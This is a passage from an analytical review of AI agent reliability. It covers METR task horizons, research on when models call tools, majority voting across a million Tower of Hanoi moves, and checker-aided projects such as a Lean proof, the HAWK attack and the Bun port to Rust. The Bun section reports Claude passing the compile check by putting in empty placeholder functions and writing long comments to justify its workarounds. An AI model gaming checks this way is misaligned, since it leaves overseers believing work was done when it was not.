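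The tasks in METR's test are also unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, with a clear goal and a program to score it. Developers can train models on tasks with those features, which is the advantage Lee saw in programming and mathematics. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running a scoring program.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the mismatch between METR's chart and real work is enormous. Naam, an investor, used figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the resulting 80% horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

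Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. METR did not measure the longer horizons. Naam estimated them by converting scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index into METR-style horizons, which adds another source of error. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of the requests at every length were impossible or hopelessly vague, no model could reach 80% at any length, and its 80% horizon would be zero. METR can remove broken tasks from its test, whereas employees give agents whatever tasks come up. But vague requests are part of real work, and OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on those in METR's original test. Naam's result is therefore more credible on the direction of the gap than on its size.

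### A working week, and work that needs judgment

On November 20, 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which gives results from a test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, Faisal reports, and the length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new test are estimates, which makes the baseline problem worse.

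With faster doubling, the delay between 50% and 99% reliability would fall from about four years to about 22 months under the half-life model. The low ratios between the 80% and 50% horizons suggest the real delay may be longer.

Progress on judgment is harder to express as a length of time. METR asked models to design new AI tests for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, Faisal writes, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR can't yet say how quickly models are improving at tasks like these, because it has so few of them and relies on human opinion rather than a program to score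 them.

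## Case reports and trials with tools, checkers and smaller steps

The cipher and running-total experiments required models to be exact without help, which few users need. A model that decodes a shift cipher badly can write a program that decodes it perfectly. For a message in capital letters without spaces, two lines of Python are enough:

```python
def decode(message, shift):
    return "".join(chr((ord(c) - 65 - shift) % 26 + 65) for c in message)
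```

Python numbers the capital letters from 65 to 90. The rest of the decoding is the subtraction that GPT-4 did almost perfectly when the message was a list of numbers. The program handles a shift of 2 just as well as a shift of 3, and it returns OWL even where OWN would be more probable. The model has to write the rule correctly once but doesn't have to apply it to every letter.

### Deciding when to use a tool

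A tool helps only if the model uses it at the right time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a test of how well models decide when to use tools. Each of its 2,700 test tasks comes with suitable tools, and the model can use them or answer directly. Some tasks are calculations, from 20 + 20 up to products of twelve-digit numbers. Others ask for facts, such as the capital of France or the date of an invented treaty that appears only in the tool's database. The rest are procedures, such as working out what a short program prints.

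The six models tested were open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Without tools, they solved 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones on average. With tools available, they used them too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive lowered their accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points, because they also skipped calls they needed. Asking them to reason first about whether to call a tool was no better. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it often described a tool call without making one.

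Sun and colleagues then recorded which tasks each model failed without tools, and trained a simple classifier to predict those failures from the network's internal numbers just before the model began its answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They used its prediction to write the opening of the model's reply, for example a sentence stating that it could solve the task directly. This reduced tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points.

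The title's claim that models "already know" is stronger than this evidence. The classifier learned from a record of failures that the model never saw. It may also rely on features of the question, such as very long numbers or unfamiliar names, that predict failure whether or not the model assesses itself. It did well within each difficulty level, so it wasn't only separating easy tasks from hard ones, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and it could have been separating those. The experiment does establish that these models had useful information that they didn't use in their choices. None of them is close to the frontier of late 2026, so the size of the problem in current agents is unknown.

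One of the paper's own examples is a good reason to use a tool even on a short message. The paper decodes NWTPYE with a shift of 11 as CIPHER, but moving each letter back 11 places gives CLIENT. "Cipher" is the more probable word in a passage about ciphers, much as "decryption" was when GPT-4 wrote it instead of "decision". The two lines of Python above would have caught the error, whether a person or a model made it.

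### A million moves without an error

No short program can read a customer's letter or judge whether a paragraph supports a claim. For steps like these, a developer can ask the model the same small question several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this method on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and gave it no tools. The reasoning models in Apple's experiments had failed at about eight disks.

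Every move was a separate request. The prompt contained the previous move, the current position and a rule that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and software passed these on to the next request. No request included the longer history, so a record of old mistakes couldn't lead to new ones. But one wrong position would still make everything after it wrong, so the software asked for each move repeatedly and accepted an answer only when it had at least $k$ more votes than any other.

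The effect of $k$ follows from a short argument. Suppose each vote is independent, goes to the correct answer with probability $p$, and otherwise goes to a single wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins. If it contains $w$ wrong votes, it contains $w+k$ correct ones, and its probability is $p^{w+k}(1-p)^{w}$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^{w}(1-p)^{w+k}$. The second probability is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times the first, whatever $w$ is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio holds for the totals:

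$$\frac{P(\text{wrong answer wins})}{P(\text{correct answer wins})}=\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k.$$

When this ratio is small, it is almost exactly the chance of a wrong step. The chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P(\text{no errors})=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

The table applies the formula to the 20-disk puzzle, with a model that gets 99% of single moves right.

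| Lead required ($k$) | Chance of a wrong step | Wrong steps expected | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, compared with 3.1 for a lead of three. This one-third increase in computation raises the chance of an error-free run from one in three to near certainty. Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to keep about the same chance of an error-free run.

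GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough. The run took more than three million requests and finished without a wrong move. One successful run can't confirm the 99.9% success rate that the formula predicts for that error rate. The votes on individual moves are better evidence, because after the first three rounds the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts.

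The experiment tested only execution, because people had supplied the rule and divided the task into moves. In a smaller trial, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into parts itself, and used voting to choose both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

### When the votes are not independent

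The formula depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini twice about each of 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong twice. This shows that most errors didn't come from the same few moves. But the sample had only about a 1% chance of including any given bad move among the million.

The full run contained repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but Meyerson and colleagues found considerably more such moves when they accepted every answer they could interpret. Many of the bad answers were long and confused, and answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The researchers therefore discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted instead of trying to repair it, which removed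 some of the repeated errors.

One move took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers printed in the paper, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2 and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The wrong answers gave the same move but two different resulting positions, which split their votes. If the positions had matched too, those votes would have counted together against the correct answer.

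*LEAD* shows what happens when most of the votes are wrong. It used Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, with the best strategy in the prompt and one request per move. On the larger puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time. Voting makes the result worse on such moves. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the correct answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and only 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten.

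The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in 50 runs. The models used a low reasoning setting.

| Model | Pieces of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting, lead of three | *LEAD*'s method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
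| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the 255-move puzzle but almost always solved the 288-move one, so length was not the obstacle. One move that the model consistently got wrong was enough to make every attempt fail. The model could not correct the mistake later because each request contained only the current position, with no sign that an earlier move had been wrong.

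When the votes disagree, *LEAD* restores a little context. The model then predicts the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before, and the software counts votes from these longer predictions. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. However, the software still accepts a wrong answer at once if all the first votes agree on it. *LEAD* also found that different models mostly struggled with different moves, so collecting votes from several models might make the errors more independent.

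### Three projects with checkers

Voting finds a model's most common answer, while a checker can find a correct answer that is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of solving it at least once. If it does, a perfect checker will pick out the solution, but a vote would almost certainly reject it. For someone with a good checker and enough money to run many attempts, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) matters more than pass^k (the chance that all k succeed).

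Three large projects from 2026 relied on checkers of different kinds.

| Project | Main check | Human part | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Lean and other proof checkers | A number theorist worked with Claude | Not known |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | Running the attack | One researcher gave occasional guidance | About 60 hours and $100,000 |
| Translation of Bun into Rust | A compiler and an existing test suite | One engineer designed and supervised the process | 11 days and about $165,000 |

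#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Levent Alpöge released the proof in November with a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. If one bad line would ruin it, a writer without a checker would need to average at most about one error per 25 million lines to have an even chance of success. Lean removes the need for such accuracy because it rejects invalid steps and the writer can try again.

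Lean can confirm that code proves a statement, but people have to check that it is the right statement, because a proof of something subtly weaker would also compile. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Volunteers copied that statement into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

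They also guarded against faults in Lean. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

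All this took about a day, and the checkers confirmed that the proof is correct, but its ideas are still not clear to other mathematicians. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he drafted with the help of several AI models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen intermediate claims in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

#### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a browser confirm that a website is genuine. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cuts the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

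The attack runs from start to finish, so a researcher can test it by choosing a key and checking whether the program recovers it. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, so the result for those keys relies on mathematics. The Hacker News (2026) at first found no independent reproduction of the key recovery. Later the same day, HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme.

The researcher who worked with Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The human guidance was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. A checker tests only what the model submits, so it can't recover an idea that the model has abandoned.

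#### Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Sumner, describes using Claude to translate the program's 535,496 lines from Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Some wrote code, and others reviewed it for faults, seeing only the changes. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the project would have needed about a year.

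The Rust compiler and Bun's own tests guided the work. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. The tests, which make more than a million checks, then compared the program's behaviour with what Bun was supposed to do. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the original and the translation. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, read much of the code, and changed the instructions when the agents went wrong.

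Claude sometimes passed the check without doing the work. When the goal was to make the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

The finished program passed every test on every platform but still had 19 known new faults, all since fixed. One fault was in a line that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the line worked for developers but never added the file for users. In another, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests stayed within that limit, but large real projects exceeded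 it.

Nineteen faults is few for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But the faults show that a million checks can miss behaviour nobody thought to test. Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust code in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's statement that this code already runs on users' machines.

### What successes leave out

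These projects became known because they succeeded. Outside checks make their results credible, and they prove that current models can do such work with help, but not how often it succeeds. If developers attempted 60 projects of this size and each had a 5% chance of success, we would expect three successes. Anthropic mentions some weaker results, including attacks on three other cryptographic designs that improved on earlier attacks by less than a factor of ten, but it doesn't list the attempts that found nothing. All three projects used Anthropic's models and involved its employees.

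The cases also can't show how much of the success came from the checkers, because automatically scored training may have made the models unusually good at proofs and programs even without a checker. The trials are more informative here because they compare the same model with and without the aid. With code, both models in Koplow and colleagues' hidden-formula experiment solved problems that they almost always failed without it. *LEAD* tested voting, which helped greatly on some puzzles and not at all on others.

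When no program can check a result, people have to check it. Alongside the attack on HAWK, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It requires $2^{105}$ encrypted messages of the attacker's choice, so nobody can run it. Both discoveries cost about $100,000. Claude spent about a week on the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic reports that its team has spent most of its time in recent months verifying Claude's results, and predicts that checking will become the bottleneck in academic cryptography too.
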